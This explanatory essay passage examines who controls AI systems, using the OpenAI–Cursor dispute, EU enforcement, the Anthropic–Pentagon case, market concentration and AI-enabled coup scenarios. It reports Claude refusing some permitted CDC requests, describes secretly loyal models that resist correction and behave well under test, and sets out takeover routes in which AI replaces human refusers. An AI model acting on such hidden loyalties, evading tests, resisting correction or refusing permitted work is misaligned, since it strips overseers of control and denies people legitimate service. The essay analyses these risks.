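Developers also decide who gets which abilities. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own safety framework. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities. A bank outside that group has to defend its network without a tool that some other organisations have. The bank is also safer from criminals who would have used the same tool, so the restriction may well be good for it. But OpenAI set the threshold, judged that its model had crossed it and chose the response, and the bank has no obvious way to appeal.

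Companies can also cut off access to their models in disputes with each other. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) announced that the programming tool Cursor would lose OpenAI's models on 12 November. SpaceX, which now includes xAI, had just bought Cursor, and OpenAI didn't trust Musk's companies to keep to its terms. OpenAI's contract with Cursor let it cancel after a change of ownership. Cursor got 76 days' notice, the most the contract provided for, but no new models during that time.

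OpenAI never carried out the threat. According to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, it extended Cursor's access on the day of the deadline and did not set a new one. On 2 December it signed a new agreement. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, would get the GPT-6 models, including Astra, with stronger protections governing how SpaceX could use them. Neither company disclosed the financial terms.

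OpenAI may have won the stronger protections by threatening to cut Cursor off, without doing so. An auditor who counted only cut-offs might conclude that OpenAI had no power over Cursor. Nobody outside the two companies knows what the protections are or what OpenAI gave up for them, so the threat's effect is hard to judge. Clubic reports speculation that OpenAI didn't want to lose a popular outlet for its models before selling shares to the public. If so, Cursor's owner had some power over OpenAI too.

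### What states can change

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as GPT and Claude, which people can use for many different tasks. It can demand documents, evaluate developers' models, and require developers to restrict, withdraw or recall them. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

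These powers are strong but slow. A change to hidden instructions that lasts 16 hours would be over before the Commission had sent its first letter. The powers are better suited to training and written rules, which change less often and leave more documents. A developer can also avoid them by keeping a model off the European market. The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

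The United States has so far relied more on persuasion. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on advanced AI. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. By Dahl's test, the accord gives the government no power over a company that would have adopted these measures anyway. No court can enforce the accord, but signatories may still take it seriously because a government has other ways to punish a company that displeases it.

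The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which had been using Claude under terms that forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

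Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing business with the company. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

The points of control offer a way to check that accusation. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic can't see what the Pentagon asks Claude, and can't alter or shut down a model after delivering it. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing the ban on the two uses, which exists only in the contract. The Pentagon's version of Claude contains a monitor that gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't block anything. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders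 had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Such a rule would give Anthropic a veto over an operation only as long as the Pentagon honored the contract.

Anthropic had more influence over a model before delivering it. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, and the model refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix the problem, and nothing in the court record suggests that anyone had meant to obstruct the agency. But the refusals show that a developer's choices can limit what a government does even when there is no contract dispute. The Pentagon can protect itself by rejecting a model that refuses too much, since it and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it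 for use.

Two courts reached opposite results. On 27 August, in the California case, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. By then the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk under a different law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered permitted. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal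 appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The rulings disagree about the facts less than their results suggest, because Anthropic can have no control over a model it has already delivered and considerable control over the next one. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree.

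The dispute is better evidence of the state's power than of Anthropic's. Agencies began cutting off Claude within hours of Trump's order, while Judge Lin's judgment came six months later. But the government didn't get what it had originally demanded, and it seems to have needed the company it was punishing. On 4 March, after the Pentagon had formally made the designation, Michael wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that "we are very close here" on a contract. In April, officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos.

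### What users can change

A user's main power over a developer is the ability to leave. The Cursor dispute shows the uses and limits of that power. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) noted that programmers could have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor by connecting their own accounts. But a right to leave doesn't guarantee continued service. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out that Europe's rules on switching cloud services protect customers who leave a provider, but not those whose provider stops serving them.

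Leaving a developer also gets harder with time. If the benefits office switches to another developer's model, it has to rewrite its instructions, repeat its tests and retrain its officers, and it may find that the new developer imposes the same restrictions. Its claimants can't switch, because they have to deal with whichever model the office picks.

Open-weight models give users more independence. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produced, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify it. The developer can no longer change the instructions or cut anyone off. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about four months. On that estimate, a user who lost access to a leading model could switch to an equally capable open-weight model within about four months, without any developer's permission.

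The estimate also gives a rough limit on how long a developer can keep an ability to itself. If open-weight models were also four months behind Astra in hacking, OpenAI's restriction on Astra's full hacking abilities would keep those abilities scarce until about January 2027. But four months is an average for general capability, and the gap in one skill could be much longer or shorter.

Users of open-weight models also face practical limits. The largest models need expensive hardware, so many users rent it from a cloud company that can cut them off just as a developer could. Whatever the developer trained into a model stays there unless the user can find and remove it. The supply of new models depends on a few companies, many of them Chinese, that could stop publishing them at any time. Users would keep the old models, but these would fall further behind the newest ones every month.

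### Measuring concentration

A user can escape one developer more easily if there are many others. Economists often measure this with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which squares each firm's percentage share of a market and adds up the results. For shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, it is

1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

A monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which in this case is about 3.3. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

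There is little recent public data on who owns AI computing capacity. IDC (2026) says that only the largest cloud companies and a few others, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Oracle and Nvidia, had previously secured chips on the scale SpaceX can give Cursor, but it doesn't give their shares. The figures below come from two 2025 sources. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Epoch AI estimated how computing performance was distributed among countries in March 2025. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns part of Anthropic, estimated how businesses divided their spending on access to language models.

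| What the shares measure | Largest shares | Index | Equal-sized holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI supercomputer performance, by country | United States 75%, China 15% | 5,850 to 5,950 | 1.7 |
| Business spending on language models, by company | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% | 2,770 to 2,914 | 3.4 to 3.6 |

(The ranges allow for the remaining 10 and 12 per cent, which could belong to one holder or to very many.)

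Both rows are rough, because Epoch's data covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing and Menlo's figures leave out consumers. Both are also old for such a fast-moving industry. They probably still support the broad conclusion that computing power is more concentrated among countries than model use is among companies.

The country figures count machines by location, and neither index measures who controls them. If an American company runs a data centre in the Gulf, the index counts all of it under the host country. The host government can cut off its electricity, but the company decides what runs on it, and the American government can stop it from getting more chips.

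The company figures don't measure how much companies depend on each other. Clubic cites a report that Anthropic pays SpaceX, whose own models compete with Claude, $1.25 billion a month for data-centre capacity. Anthropic's 40 per cent share of spending therefore depends partly on a rival's machines. Further up the supply chain, one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, so a concentration index for that stage would be close to 10,000. TSMC could slow the whole industry, but it doesn't decide which households get rent support.

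Even where market shares determine votes, voting power isn't proportional to share. Suppose the four firms with 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent had to agree on a safety standard, and a proposal needed the support of firms with more than half the market. The firms with 30 and 20 per cent would have equal voting power, because each would decide the outcome in 3 of the 8 possible combinations of the others' votes, compared with 5 for the largest firm and 1 for the smallest.

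### Seizing a state with fewer people

Concentration matters most if whoever controls the leading AI systems could use them to take control of everything else. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize a state. Anyone attempting this has always needed many others to help, such as soldiers to hold the streets and officials to run the ministries. Some coups have failed because these people refused, and the risk of refusal has presumably deterred many more. If AI systems could do the work instead, people could no longer stop a coup by refusing to help.

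In the terms of RAND's model, AI would shrink the smallest decisive coalition, meaning the fewest people needed to take over a country. Suppose a coup needs the cooperation of 1,000 people, each with a 1 per cent chance of refusing, and a single refusal would wreck it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. If AI systems that never refuse replace all but 20 of them, the chance rises to 82 per cent.

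Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. An insider at a developer could secretly train a model to serve him, and the hidden loyalty might spread as governments adopted the model and it helped to train its successors. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to a model far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking and weapons design.

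There is good reason to doubt that a coup using machines in place of soldiers is close. No existing AI system can do what soldiers do, and an army of machines would take years to build, during which other people would notice. This is less reassuring about the long run, because a government could automate its forces for ordinary military reasons and later have a leader who misused them.

Rivals might also have systems nearly as good. A four-month lead leaves little time to plan and carry out a coup. Davidson and colleagues worry about a period when AI systems do most AI research, since a small lead could then become a large one before anyone else caught up. The argument depends in large part on whether this would happen.

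The arithmetic above also overstates how well the need for human cooperation has protected people, because soldiers don't decide independently. Naunihal Singh, a political scientist who studied coups in Ghana, argues that they mostly try to join whichever side they expect to win, so a plotter who seems certain of success may face hardly any refusals. Copies of one AI system would be even less independent. If its developer had reliably trained it to refuse to help with a coup, every copy would refuse, but if someone had secretly removed that training, none would. Protection would then depend more on the system's written rules and training, and on who could secretly change them, than on the consciences of a thousand officers.

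Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers adopt clear rules against helping with coups, check models for secret loyalties and share powerful abilities with several parties. They also recommend that governments avoid depending on one supplier. However, giving more people access to the strongest systems could weaken the state. Bullock and colleagues fear both a state that becomes too powerful and one that loses its authority because private groups have advanced AI too.

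### Telling the possible holders apart

The benefits office could rerun its claims because it knew what had changed. An outsider usually sees only that a system's advice has shifted. That shift could reflect the power of the developer, the deployer or a government, and Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues would add the system itself to this list. The shift could also be an accident that serves nobody.

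*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts the risks of AI in a similar way. Its categories are deliberate misuse by people, systems that pursue goals their makers didn't intend, and harms that emerge when many systems and institutions interact. Grey and Segerie admit that many cases fit more than one category. Their misuse category also doesn't distinguish developers from deployers, which an auditor trying to locate power has to do.

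Suppose self-employed claimants start getting worse advice, and nobody admits to having changed anything.

| Possible source | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| The developer | Every office that uses the model sees the shift on the same date, and it disappears when they go back to the old version |
| The office | Only this office sees it, and it began when somebody edited the instructions or a cut-off score |
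| The government | Offices with different developers' models all see it, soon after a new law or order |
| The system's own aims | It continues after people correct the instructions, and fades when the system appears to detect a test |
| Nobody | It traces back to a fault or a change in the data, and stops when someone fixes it |

Finding out who benefits also gives some evidence of who holds power, but a party can benefit from decisions it did not influence. For example, the treasury saves money when the office refuses more claims, even if the treasury had nothing to do with the refusals.

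The hardest case to settle is the secret loyalty that Davidson and colleagues describe. A model that an insider has trained to serve him would resist correction and behave well under test, just like a model that had developed its own aims. An auditor might not be able to tell from the model's outputs alone whether the machine or an employee had seized power. The evidence would be in the training data, the record of who edited them, and the messages between the people involved. All of these belong to the developer, which may itself be the suspect. The Commission can demand documents and access to a model's source code from companies that sell in Europe, so it could at least begin an inquiry. The claimants and the office that bought the system would have to rely on what the developer chose to tell them.
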